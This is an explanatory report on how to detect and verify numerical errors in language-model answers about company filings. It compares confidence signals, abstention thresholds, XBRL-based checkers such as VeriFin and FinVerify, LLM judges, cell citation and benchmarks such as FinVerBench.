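The probe has a clear advantage on confident answers, but a baseline of 0.5 makes it look better than it is. A probe trained on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about finance, still reached 0.625, so it must have used surface features of the text. The original probe also did nearly as well before the model had written anything, so it may partly be detecting that a question is difficult.

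The probe transfers poorly to other data. When Wang trained it on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, another set of questions about annual reports, or vice versa, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe was usually worse than signals available from the model's output. Even when the probe was trained on TAT-QA itself, the confident answers there included too few errors to establish that it had an advantage.

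A finance department would therefore have to train its own probe on the kind of questions it asks, using a few thousand graded answers. It would also have to run the model itself, since services such as Claude and ChatGPT do not give customers access to the model's internal states. Wang switched off reasoning mode in the one model that had it and did not test larger models, so the results may not hold for current leading systems.

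### What each signal misses

| Signal | How a system obtains it | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model whether its answer is true | Wrong operations and signs in answers that the model gives consistently |
| Token probabilities | Record how likely each token was | The same, since a wrong digit can be a very likely one |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times | Any misreading that recurs each time |
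| Internal states | Train a probe on a model the company runs itself | Errors on new kinds of question; scale errors, where it has no consistent advantage |

If a converter has removed the brackets that mark Apple's nonoperating expense of 321 as negative, the model will add it to operating income instead of subtracting it. Eight repeats will give the same wrong answer, which makes it look reliable. A probe may not help either, because the model has correctly processed a table that was already wrong. All these signals come from the model, so they are poor at revealing errors introduced before the text reached it.

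Selection errors cause a similar problem when the model picks the same wrong row every time. They made up 27–38% of the confident wrong answers in Wang's test. A classifier that combined the output signals reached an AUROC of 0.57–0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.66–0.76 for the probe. The probe's advantage was larger for sign errors, where it reached 0.74–0.81 and the classifier reached 0.47–0.61.

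Agreement between repeated answers is a more useful signal for some models than for others. It was the best single signal for Llama-3.1-8B, which often changed its answer when it was wrong, but among the weakest for Qwen3-8B, which tended to repeat its mistakes. It also takes a lot of computation, since it requires eight extra answers per question. In Guo and colleagues' comparison of detectors on financial claims, SelfCheckGPT, which relies on this kind of agreement, had the lowest F1 score, 72.8 out of 100.

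Cautious wording is not a reliable sign of doubt. Filings often use words like "approximately", and such language caused 52% of the false rejects by Guo and colleagues' detector. A confidence level that the model states in words, such as "90% sure", is itself text generated by the same model. Wang's self-assessment is more precise because it compares the probabilities of "true" and "false", but it still performed poorly on confident answers.

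### Where to set the threshold

A signal becomes useful when the system has a rule for acting on it. The rule is usually a threshold. If the signal falls below it, the system withholds the answer or sends it to a person. Withholding an answer is called abstention, and the share of questions the system still answers is called coverage. Rule-based checkers can also abstain when they have no rule or data for a case.

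Wang's results for Qwen3-8B show the trade-off. The model got 30.1% of the FinQA questions wrong, or about 301 in 1,000. The table shows the effect of withholding the answers that the probe rates most suspicious.

| Coverage | Answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers let through | Precision of accepted answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 301 | 70% |
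| 90% | 100 | 81 | 19 | 220 | 76% |
| 80% | 200 | 135 | 65 | 166 | 79% |
| 70% | 300 | 175 | 125 | 126 | 82% |

The first 100 refusals are worthwhile, because 81 of the answers they withhold are wrong. Of the next 100 answers, 54 are wrong, and of the 100 after that, only 40. Each successive group of 100 refusals therefore removes fewer errors and more correct answers.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Withholding the last 100 answers blocks 40 wrong ones but also loses 60 correct ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. An analyst looking for companies to study further might keep those answers. Someone preparing a published report should withhold them, and would also need a better system, because 18% of the accepted answers are wrong even at 70% coverage.

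### NumTrace's refusals

In NumTrace, the models decided when to refuse. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 17.4% of the 1,579 requested fields, GPT-6 Astra 17.8% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 3.3%. The share of scored numbers with the right binding was 93.8% for Claude, 94.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 84.6% for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek looks clearly worst.

These percentages exclude refusals. A rough calculation that includes them assumes that each model filled every field it did not refuse, and that those answers passed at the same rate as its scored numbers.

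| Per 100 requested fields | Right binding | Wrong binding | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78 | 4 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82 | 15 | 3 |

On this estimate, DeepSeek supplies the most correctly bound figures, despite having the lowest pass rate. It also supplies about three times as many wrong ones. Compared with Claude, it gives a user four or five more usable figures per 100 fields and about ten more errors. For most financial work, the extra errors outweigh the extra usable figures because nothing distinguishes the two.

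The estimate is too rough to rank the models. The scoring program could not assess 36.8% of the numbers that Claude wrote, compared with 20.8% for DeepSeek and 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The unassessed numbers may be better or worse than the rest.

Some refusals are also more justified than others. Claude refused to answer for about 275 fields, but at most 116 fields in the whole test had no reference answer, so the researchers had an answer for at least 159 of the fields it refused. Some of these refusals may still have been right, because the search often failed to find all the evidence. A model that receives none of the rows for a holding should refuse to state the holding's size, even though the filing contains it.

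Some published results count refusals and errors together. Guo and colleagues cite an older test in which GPT-4 Turbo "incorrectly answered or refused" 81% of questions about SEC filings. After a refusal, the analyst has to search the filing, while a wrong figure may go straight into the valuation, so the 81% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of each it includes.

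## Checking an answer against the filed data

Signals from the model itself tend not to reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Tagged XBRL facts come from the company, so a program can use them to check the model's answer. If it can find the facts that a question asks about, and has a formula from somewhere other than that answer, it can calculate the figure and compare it with the model's.

VeriFin, the checker that Hall and colleagues published in August 2026, checks answers against the filed data. Its verdict is "verified", "violated" or, if it cannot establish the facts or the formula, "abstain". A false accept is a wrong answer that a checker passes, and a false reject is a right answer that it turns down.

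### How VeriFin checks a number

Suppose someone asks a model for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025 and it answers $57,467 million, the total for 2024. VeriFin treats the answer as an untrusted claim and sets it aside until the end.

A language model first uses the question and the retrieved passages to write a plan that lists the metric, period, unit, inputs and formula. Here the inputs are research and development expenses and selling, general and administrative expenses, both for fiscal 2025.

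Code then matches each input to a filed XBRL fact. It looks for the right concept in the company's calculation linkbase, then in a prepared list of 126 financial concepts, and as a last resort compares the wording of the row label with the tag labels. The fact must also have the right period and unit. VeriFin takes the value from the filed fact, even if the language model read a different figure from the page.

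VeriFin also requires a source for the formula and accepts four, in this order: an operation stated in the question, the calculation linkbase, a registry of 59 metric definitions, and a definition in the text of the filing. If none of them gives a complete and unambiguous formula, it abstains. For Apple's operating expenses, the formula comes from the linkbase and is the sum of the two expense lines.

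Finally, VeriFin passes everything to Z3, a solver that works out whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. The conditions are

(x₁ = m₁) and … and (xₙ = mₙ) and (v̂ = f(x₁, …, xₙ)) and (|v̂ − v| ≤ τ)

Here m₁ to mₙ are the filed values, f is the formula, v̂ is its result and v is the model's answer. The tolerance τ is half a unit in the last digit the filing reports, which is 0.5 million for a figure in whole millions and 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal.

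With Apple's facts, v̂ = 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151, so an answer of 62,151 passes. An answer of 57,467 differs by 4,684, so the conditions cannot all hold and VeriFin rejects it. For a single sum, one line of ordinary code would give the same result, but Z3 also lists the conflicting conditions. This list shows a reviewer what the answer was checked against and whether it is too high or too low.

The last step is a deterministic check, but it depends on a plan that a language model wrote. If the planner also misread the question as being about fiscal 2024, its plan would retrieve 31,370 and 26,097 and add them to get 57,467, and the check would confirm the wrong answer. The method therefore works best when the planner and the answering model make different mistakes.

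### VeriFin's results

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions. They created one set, XBRLFiling, which has 600 questions about subtotals in the 10-Ks of 28 American companies. The other two sets are 403 questions from TAT-DQA, a collection based on financial reports, and 67 from FinanceBench, which is based on SEC filings. The table shows three of the six models.

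| Questions | Answers from | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Abstained | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XBRLFiling (600) | Qwen3-30B | 304 | 63 | 0 | 2 | 99.7% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 455 | 46 | 0 | 7 | 98.8% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| TAT-DQA (403) | Qwen3-30B | 196 | 73 | 0 | 82 | 79.7% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 244 | 55 | 0 | 80 | 80.1% |
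| | GPT-5.5 | 282 | 28 | 0 | 80 | 80.1% |
| FinanceBench (67) | Qwen3-30B | 24 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 77.6% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 80.6% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 70.1% |

VeriFin accepted no wrong answers from any of the six models. On XBRLFiling it rejected all 1,375 wrong answers in total, which is strong evidence for questions of that kind. The evidence from FinanceBench is much weaker. VeriFin accepted only 34 of GPT-5.5's answers there, so even though none of them were wrong, the true precision of accepted answers could be as low as about 90%.

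False rejections matter more as the answering model improves. GPT-5.5 got only three of the 600 XBRLFiling questions wrong. VeriFin rejected all three wrong answers but also 37 right ones, so 37 of its 40 rejections were false. An analyst who sees a rejection in that situation should first suspect that the checker is wrong.

Some of these false rejects came from binding errors in the check. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts for fiscal 2026. In another, it mistook net property, plant and equipment (the value after depreciation) for the gross amount and adjusted for depreciation again. Other false rejects came from different sign conventions. Similarly, when VeriFin abstained, it was often because it could not connect values in the filing to the concepts in the question.

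A rejection can help the model correct its answer. When Hall and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to revise wrong XBRLFiling answers without saying what was wrong, it corrected 23.1%. With VeriFin's list of conflicting conditions, it corrected 40.5% at the first attempt and 55.6% within three. They scored the two kinds of feedback on different sets of answers, so the gain is only indicative. They also tested revision only on wrong answers. With GPT-5.5 on XBRLFiling, an automatic repair loop would mostly send right answers back for revision.

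### Questions that suit the checker

XBRLFiling is an easy test for VeriFin in one respect, because Hall and colleagues built its questions and reference answers from the sums that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin reads the same declarations. The test therefore measures whether VeriFin finds the right sum and the right facts. It provides little evidence of how VeriFin performs on questions for which no company has declared a formula.

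The other two sets also favour VeriFin, though less. Of the registry's 59 metric definitions, 19 are specific to FinanceBench. For TAT-DQA, Hall and colleagues kept only questions with a matching SEC filing and usable XBRL data, and VeriFin still abstained on 20% to 38% of the answers, depending on the model. Coverage would probably be lower on an analyst's ordinary questions.

A practical objection is that VeriFin has already calculated the figure whenever it reaches a verdict by this method. Someone who only wants Apple's operating expenses could have a program take them from the tagged facts without asking a language model. The check is more useful for a memo or draft report that already contains figures, whoever wrote them.

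### LLM judges on the same answers

The usual alternative is an LLM judge, which needs no tags or formula registry and can return a verdict on any answer. Hall and colleagues gave LLM judges the same answers they gave VeriFin.

When checking Qwen3-30B's answers to XBRLFiling questions, the judge accepted 166 right answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 right answers and no wrong ones. The judge almost matched VeriFin on GPT-5.5's answers to the same questions. It accepted one wrong answer and got 92.7% of its decisions correct, while VeriFin accepted no wrong answers and got 93.8% correct. But only three of GPT-5.5's answers were wrong, so accepting every answer unread would have given a precision of 99.5%.

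The judge of GPT-5.5's answers did badly on the datasets where that model made more mistakes. It accepted nine wrong answers on FinanceBench and 31 on TAT-DQA. The published rates imply that it rejected only one wrong answer on FinanceBench and at most one on TAT-DQA, so it approved almost everything.

Guan and colleagues used the same judging prompt with Claude Haiku 4.5 and found the opposite fault. This judge rejected 247 of 501 correct answers on XBRLFiling and 338 of 541 on TAT-QA. A judge's verdicts therefore depend heavily on the model behind it and on the answers it receives. Before relying on a judge, a finance department should test it on a few hundred of its own answers, including enough wrong ones to show whether the judge ever rejects them.

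### FinVerify's five checks

Recalculating a figure from filed facts doesn't catch every kind of error. An agent may use a report that was not yet public on the date in question, or compare two companies in different years. In FinVerify (November 2026), Guan and colleagues combine VeriFin's approach with other checks based on their count of 190 wrong agent answers.

| Check | An answer fails if |
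|---|---|
| Time | It cites a document published after the date the question sets |
| Source | A number contradicts the filed fact |
| Comparability | The inputs differ in period, unit, scale, entity or accounting basis, or the result is not in the unit requested |
| Accounting | Rerunning the calculation gives a different result, or the result breaks a sum the company declared |
| Definition | The formula differs from the one in the question or, failing that, from the standard definition |

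A language model extracts the inputs from the evidence and supplies a word-for-word quote for each. Code then discards any quote that does not appear in the evidence or does not contain the number. This removes invented quotes, but the model can still attach the wrong year to a genuine one.

Fixed rules then determine which checks apply. For example, every number needs a source check, but the time check applies only if there is a cut-off date. FinVerify accepts an answer if all applicable checks pass. It rejects the answer if any check proves a violation, and abstains if none does but a required check lacks evidence.

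One answer about Texas Instruments shows why the formula used to check an answer should not come from the answer itself. Asked for total current assets in fiscal 2025, a model gave $8,946 million. FinVerify reconstructed the calculation from the excerpt as 3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102, which is correct arithmetic on real figures from the right year. The company's linkbase lists five items in that total, and the model had left out the fifth, inventory of $4,804 million. The correct total is $13,750 million, so the accounting check rejected the answer, which had passed every other check that applied.

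Guan and colleagues ran FinVerify and an LLM judge on five sets of answers. The agent answers are the 357 multi-step analyses from Snorkel's dataset, 167 of which are correct. "Accept all" is the precision of a workflow with no check.

| Answers | Checker | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Abstained | Precision | Accept all |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent answers (357) | FinVerify | 69 | 21 | 65 | 67 | 76.7% | 46.8% |
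| | LLM judge | 155 | 120 | 12 | 1 | 56.4% | |
| XBRLFiling (600) | FinVerify | 484 | 1 | 17 | 4 | 99.8% | 83.9% |
| | LLM judge | 254 | 4 | 247 | 3 | 98.4% | |
| FinanceBench (67) | FinVerify | 29 | 4 | 6 | 17 | 87.9% | 67.2% |
| | LLM judge | 23 | 10 | 22 | 0 | 69.7% | |
| FinQA (600) | FinVerify | 397 | 49 | 46 | 83 | 89.0% | 83.9% |
| | LLM judge | 150 | 26 | 333 | 24 | 85.2% | |
| TAT-QA (600) | FinVerify | 501 | 43 | 13 | 39 | 92.1% | 90.9% |
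| | LLM judge | 203 | 15 | 338 | 5 | 93.1% | |

FinVerify accepted 21 wrong agent answers, compared with 120 for the judge. But it also accepted only 69 of the 167 right answers, rejecting 65 and abstaining on 33. A person would still have to check the 267 of 357 answers that it did not accept, and nearly a quarter of those it did accept are wrong. That may suit a team that reviews every answer and wants to know where to start, but it would not justify publishing the accepted answers unread.

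The comparison also favours FinVerify because it had access to the 10-K tables behind the agents' work, while the judge had only the record of each agent's run. On XBRLFiling and FinanceBench, only FinVerify had the full filings. Guan and colleagues also drew their five categories from the same 190 wrong answers they used in the test, so results on new agent answers may be worse. They did not switch off individual checks to measure what each contributes.

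### Four false accepts or none

For XBRLFiling and FinanceBench, Guan and colleagues reused the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for VeriFin's tests, along with their labels, so the two checkers judged the same 667 answers.

| | VeriFin | FinVerify |
|---|---:|---:|
| XBRLFiling: right answers accepted, of 501 | 455 | 484 |
| XBRLFiling: wrong answers accepted, of 99 | 0 | 1 |
| FinanceBench: right answers accepted, of 45 | 28 | 29 |
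| FinanceBench: wrong answers accepted, of 22 | 0 | 4 |

The four answers counted as false accepts on FinanceBench may be correct but mislabelled. The reference answers are sentences, and the numbers that FinVerify accepted agree with them. One answer was 20.0 where the reference has "approximately $20 billion", and another was −3.0 where the reference describes a fall from 24.6% to 21.6%. The LLM judge also accepted all four. If the labels are wrong, FinVerify made no false accepts on FinanceBench, and VeriFin rejected or abstained on four correct answers. Guan and colleagues also use the four to illustrate the danger that a consistent answer based on the wrong item can pass, but their two examples fit the labelling explanation better.

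The paper does not explain the one false accept on XBRLFiling, but a gap in the declared sums may have caused it. For nine of the 600 answers, FinVerify had no declared sum to check against, so it tested only whether the answer's own calculation was consistent, and it accepted five of the nine.

The checkers also set different tolerances for rounding. For Apple's operating expenses of $62,151 million, VeriFin allows a difference of $0.5 million, while FinVerify's solver allows 0.01%, or about $6 million. The solver also accepts a result that is 100 times too large or too small, so that 8.3 can match 0.083, and relies on the comparability check to catch real scale errors. Because of these differences, a small gap in false accepts is a poor basis for choosing between the two. On XBRLFiling, FinVerify accepted one more wrong answer and 29 more right ones than VeriFin.

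### FinGround: one claim at a time

VeriFin checks numerical answers, but an analyst's draft contains whole sentences. FinGround, by Guo and colleagues, splits a text into claims and checks each one. The sentence "Apple's gross margin rose to 46.9% of sales in fiscal 2025" contains a calculated figure and a comparison with the year before, and either could be wrong on its own.

FinGround sorts claims into six types: single figures, dates and periods, facts about an entity, comparisons, references to regulations, and calculated figures. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formula templates, fetches the inputs from table cells and recalculates, allowing a difference of 0.5%. Apple's gross margin, for example, is 195,201 ÷ 416,161 = 46.9%. The same tolerance on Apple's operating expenses would be $311 million, which is far too loose for a sum of reported figures. A small language model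 labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The system then rewrites the claims that fail and cites the source table cell or paragraph for each.

Guo and colleagues tested the detector on 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Of the claims it flagged, 92.7% were wrong. Calculated figures were wrong most often, at 28.4%, compared with 8.3% for references to regulations.

On FinQA, 18.6% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers were contradicted or unverifiable, compared with 3.6% in FinGround's. Much of this gap came from better search, since GPT-4o's rate fell to 11.3% when it received the same passages as FinGround. With those passages, GPT-4o's final answers were right 75.8% of the time, slightly more than FinGround's 75.1%. So checking and rewriting removed most of the remaining unsupported claims but did not produce more correct answers. The measure may also favour FinGround,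 since "contradicted" and "unverifiable" are the verdicts that trigger its rewriting.

Rewriting a failed claim can introduce a new error, as it did in 4.1% of a sample of 300 rewritten claims. FinGround can also remove failed claims instead of rewriting them, which is safer for a published report, provided that someone sees what it removed.

### Citing the cell

Much financial material has no XBRL tags, because private companies file no 10-K and finance departments don't tag their own workbooks. FinVerify's results on FinQA and TAT-QA show how much less a checker can do without tags. It had only a passage and a table for each question, and on TAT-QA it accepted 43 wrong answers and rejected four. Its precision was 92.1%, only slightly above the 90.9% from accepting every answer.

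The simplest substitute for a tag is a citation to the exact cell. In a four-week trial of FinGround, 24 analysts at one firm strongly preferred references such as "Table 3, Row: Operating Income, Col: FY2024" over paragraph references, because they could check a figure in seconds instead of minutes. The trial had no control group.

Language models are not reliable at producing such citations. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured the precision and recall of their citations on 1,500 questions, including 513 about tables from airlines' 10-Ks. Precision is the share of cited cells that belong to the evidence, and recall is the share of the evidence that the citation includes. For a question about Apple's operating expenses in 2025, a citation that gives both expense lines for 2025 and 2024 has 100% recall but 50% precision.

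When the researchers gave GPT-4o a few examples and asked it to cite cells in the airline tables, its precision was 2.2% and its recall was 4.3%. Their own system, which splits the question into smaller ones and finds the cells for each, had a precision of 52.4% and a recall of 95.2%. It found nearly all the evidence, but about half the cells it cited were unnecessary. When the system did not trim the table first, its precision on the airline tables rose to 86.3% and its recall fell only to 93.1%. Trimming helped on Wikipedia tables, so a setting that works in general may be wrong for financial statements. The system also handles only one table at a time.

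A model can give the right answer and still cite the wrong cell. *ViTaB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gave open models with two to 38 billion parameters a question, a table and the correct answer, and asked them which cells supported it. With Markdown tables, the four models with about four billion parameters cited the right cells 26% of the time on average, although they could answer 55% of the questions. They found the right row in 72% of cases but the right column in only 30%. In an income statement the column is usually the year, so that weakness would produce citations to the wrong period. With JSON tables, the same four models cited the right cells less than 1% of the time. The study did not include the leading closed models, which may do better.

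A system can avoid part of the problem by having the model give a cell address instead of the number. A program then reads the value in that cell and puts it into the answer with its row label and column heading. If the model picks the wrong cell, the answer is still wrong, but the number always matches its citation, and a reader can see "2024" beside a figure that should be for 2025. A matching citation does not prove that the binding is right, as in the example of the 256 Take-Two shares.

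### Adding up again and using a second source

Without a linkbase, a checker can still use the subtotals printed in a table. Suppose Apple's income statement were an untagged internal workbook and a model gave 57,467 as operating expenses for 2025. Subtracting this figure from 2025 gross profit gives 4,684 more than the operating income printed in the same column, so the checker can detect the error. If the model took every figure from the wrong year's column, the sums would still agree, so the checker also has to compare the column heading with the period in the question.

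An internal workbook has no company declaration of which rows add up to which total, so someone has to write that list. A finance department can do this once for a monthly report with a fixed layout. It shouldn't leave the list to the model that answers the question, because a calculation can omit a row and still be consistent with itself, as FinVerify's Texas Instruments case shows.

A second source can catch errors that checking the totals cannot. The cash balance in a private company's management accounts should match the bank statement, after allowing for payments in transit. A fund's total value should match the fund administrator's report. The checker has to obtain this source separately from the data being checked. Two models that read the same faulty conversion of a table will agree on a wrong figure, such as a positive 321, so their agreement does not confirm that the figure is correct.

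### Sustainability tables

Sustainability reports combine most of these difficulties. They contain figures on emissions, energy, water and waste, usually in PDF tables with no common layout. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) describes key climate figures as missing, inconsistently reported or available only in unstructured PDFs. *New Benchmark Dataset for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025), a notice from LMU Munich, reports that about half of 139 company reports contained no usable emissions data. A checker that cannot abstain is of little use for those reports, because the right answer is that there is no figure.

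*GRI-QA* (Contalbo, Pederzoli and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test, with 4,089 questions about 204 environmental tables from 30 German, French and Italian companies, sorted by the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) standards, which many companies follow. Annotators corrected the tables by hand, so badly converted tables cannot explain the errors. GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step, averaged 72.7% on questions about one table and 34.1% on questions that combined tables from several companies. Human experts scored 87.1% and 69.2% on samples of the same questions.

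The errors that stand out are invented or altered values in simple lookups and mistakes in unit conversion. Contalbo and colleagues examined 177 wrong answers in which the model only had to copy a figure, and in 173 of them the value was not in the table. A program that searches the table for the number would flag these errors, even without tags. Unit errors arise when, for example, one company reports energy in gigajoules and another in gigawatt-hours, so the model has to convert a figure before comparing them. Among 38 errors on questions about five tables, 22 involved a wrong or missing conversion.

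In *CLARIESG*, Santacroce, Contalbo and colleagues (2026) built a system that converts units in a separate step and then has the model write a program for the calculation. The table shows average scores with GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | One table | Several tables |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning in text | 72.7% | 32.4% |
| With a program | 65.7% | 41.2% |
| With unit conversion and a program | 64.8% | 48.4% |

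The extra steps help when figures come from several companies but do harm when one table is enough, so a system should use them only for comparisons. With the newer GPT-5-mini, the full method scored 79.1% on 450 questions about several tables, while ChatGPT 5.1 scored 42.2%. That gap overstates the method's benefit because ChatGPT had to search complete reports, whereas the researchers' system received the correct, hand-cleaned tables. Adding two irrelevant tables per company lowered the system's score only to 77.6%, but it still did not have to find the right table in a long PDF.

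The paper's own diagram contains a conversion error. It gives the rule "MWh = GJx3.6", but one megawatt-hour is 3.6 gigajoules, so the gigajoules should be divided by 3.6. A company that used 36,000 gigajoules used 10,000 megawatt-hours. The printed rule would give 129,600, about 13 times as much, and a program would apply it without any error message. A checker should take conversion factors from a fixed list that a person has verified, and keep the original figure and unit beside the converted one. Comparing the result with the company's figure for the previous year would also reveal a jump of that size.

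## Checking whether a set of statements is consistent

Language models can also review figures that other people have prepared. An accountant might give a model a company's draft balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement and ask whether the numbers agree. This is harder than verifying a single answer, because the model has to work out which figures to compare. Most of the statements it reviews are likely to be correct, so a model that raises many false alarms is of little use even if it finds every error.

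### How statements can contradict themselves

A consistent set of statements satisfies several kinds of accounting identity. The examples are Apple's figures for 2025, in millions of dollars.

| Kind | What must agree | Apple in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Items and their subtotal | 34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151 |
| | Assets, and liabilities plus equity | 359,241 = 285,508 + 73,733 |
| Links between statements | Net income on the income statement and at the start of the cash flow statement | 112,010 on both |
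| | Closing cash on the cash flow statement and cash on the balance sheet | 35,934 on both |
| Opening and closing balances | Opening cash plus the year's change, and closing cash | 29,943 + 5,991 = 35,934 |
| | This year's opening cash and last year's closing cash | 29,943 in both years |

Some of these relations can fail for harmless reasons. A company may include restricted cash, which it cannot freely spend, in its cash flow statement but list it under another heading on the balance sheet. The two cash figures then differ although both are correct.

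Long reports also repeat figures. According to *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025), more than 20% of the numerical facts in disclosure documents appear more than once. In its example, a company gives its net assets of $49,120 million in three tables, so a late correction to one would leave the other two out of date. Contradictions can also involve words. For the test in Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?*, financial experts planted conflicting numbers, conflicting statements and wrong page references in documents with a median length of about 60 pages.

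### Planted errors in the statements of 43 companies

FinVerBench, which Panda published in May 2026, tests whether models can find errors in the three main financial statements without flagging correct statements. Panda took tagged data from the 10-Ks of 43 large American companies and built a simplified set of statements for each. A program then made altered copies, each with one wrong number. Most changes were between 0.5% and 20% of the original value.

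The models received 105 cases, of which 43 were clean and 62 had an error. Their prompt contained a checklist of accounting relations and instructions to flag only clear errors and ignore small rounding differences. The false alarm rate is the share of clean statements that a reviewer flags, and recall is the share of errors it catches.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 62 | Clean statements flagged, of 43 | False alarm rate |
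|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 9 | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 22 | 51.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 58 | 32 | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54 | 36 | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 41 | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 41 | 95.3% |
| Seven other models, each | 62 | 43 | 100% |
| Fifteen fixed rules | 32 | 0 | 0% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements, and seven of those flagged every one: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and MiniMax M2.5. Only Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than the other two Claude models, classified all 105 cases correctly. A finance department that upgrades its model should therefore test the new one on clean statements again. Stronger models have appeared since May, and this test cannot show whether they have the same fault.

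A single summary score can hide a high false alarm rate. Flagging all 105 cases without reading them gives an F1 score of 74.3%, higher than the fixed rules (68.1%) or Gemma (60.8%). Anyone comparing reviewers should therefore ask for the false alarm rate separately.

### Why correct statements looked wrong

The models' arithmetic was usually right, but they wrongly treated the lines shown as a complete list. Panda found that 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms pointed to a real but harmless difference between figures.

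Apple's balance sheet for September 2023 shows how this happens. The full statement lists six kinds of current assets, in millions of dollars:

29,965 (cash) + 31,590 (securities) + 29,508 (accounts receivable) + 31,477 (other receivables) + 6,331 (inventories) + 14,695 (other) = 143,566

FinVerBench's simplified statements list total current assets but only three of the items in it: cash, accounts receivable and inventory. For Apple, these three items add up to 65,804, which is 77,762 less than the total. Nothing is wrong with the balance sheet, but the checklist tests whether the three items equal total current assets. GPT-4.1 made this mistake with Cisco, reporting an error after comparing the three items' sum of $18.2 billion with total current assets of $35.0 billion.

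Other items on the checklist are also wrong for many companies. One tests whether operating income equals gross profit less operating expenses and depreciation. Apple's expenses already include depreciation, so subtracting the $11,698 million again would give operating income of $121,352 million instead of $133,050 million. Faulty formulas for operating income caused 11 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, more than any other cause. Another item tests whether retained earnings, the profits a company has kept, change by net income minus dividends. This leaves out share buybacks, which can also reduce retained earnings.

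Some of the "clean" statements may have contained errors. GPT-4.1 subtracted Amazon's tax from its pre-tax income and got $60.9 billion, while the statement gave net income of $77.7 billion. Panda attributes the gap to omitted items such as Amazon's share of the profits of companies it partly owns. But $16.8 billion seems large for such items, and a wrong tag in the extracted data could also explain the gap. Panda confirmed only that each clean set balanced and that net income and cash matched between statements. Those checks would not have revealed such an error.

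The checklist probably caused many of the false alarms, but perhaps not all. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean statement when Panda used a prompt without the checklist, and when the prompt included examples. Panda has written another version that tells models not to assume the visible items make up the whole subtotal, but has not tested it. A finance department could try that instruction on statements it knows to be correct.

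### Fifteen rules and thirty rules

Fixed rules can have the same problem. Panda wrote a program with 15 rules, such as assets = liabilities + equity, and ran it on all 1,942 altered sets of statements. It caught 52.8% of the errors with no false alarms. It caught changes as small as 0.5% in figures covered by a rule, but missed errors of 20% in figures that no rule covered. The program caught every broken link between statements, but only 31% of the errors in totals and 14% of those in comparisons between years.

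When Panda increased the rules to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every set of statements without errors. The added rules included relations that are false for most companies. One required capital expenditure, the money spent on property and equipment, to equal the total cash flow from investing. Companies also buy and sell securities and other businesses, so the two figures can differ by more than 1,000%. Apple's investing activities brought in $15,195 million in 2025, although buying equipment uses cash.

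The 15 rules raised no false alarms, but this is limited evidence of their reliability because Panda chose relations that already held in the clean data. A new company's statement could legitimately break one of these relations. A better rule would first test whether the statement contains every item in the sum and return "cannot check" if one is missing.

### Why older models did not flag correct tables

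Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on false alarms in an earlier study, *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 tables from the statements of large companies. Neither model flagged a correct table, and both detected an error in every faulty one. These models are much older than most of those in FinVerBench, so greater ability cannot explain the difference.

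The inputs can explain it. The tables in the 2025 study included every line needed to calculate their subtotals. Each table also came with a list of invented transactions that added up to its rows. For example, $32,500 million of unpaid iPhone sales less $2,992 million of bad debts gives the $29,508 million of receivables in Apple's balance sheet. The models could compare each row with its transactions instead of guessing which lines belonged to a total.

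The researchers concluded that using language models as a first step is safe because they create no extra work through false alarms. That conclusion applies at most to complete tables with matching records. Real companies have far too many transactions to fit in a prompt, and those transactions aren't written to add up to one row.

Even under these favourable conditions, the models were much worse at explaining errors than at detecting them. In tables with one error, GPT-4 named the type of error correctly in 89.9% of cases and found the right row in 73.7%, but the first accounting standard it cited was correct in only 26.2%. It completed every part of the task, including correcting the table, in 4.1% of cases. A reviewer would therefore still have to investigate most of its warnings.

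### Errors that gave themselves away

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score in FinVerBench is partly due to how the program created the errors. Increasing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise contains only whole millions. In some of its explanations, Claude pointed to the odd decimals, and in others it found a real contradiction, such as two different figures for net income.

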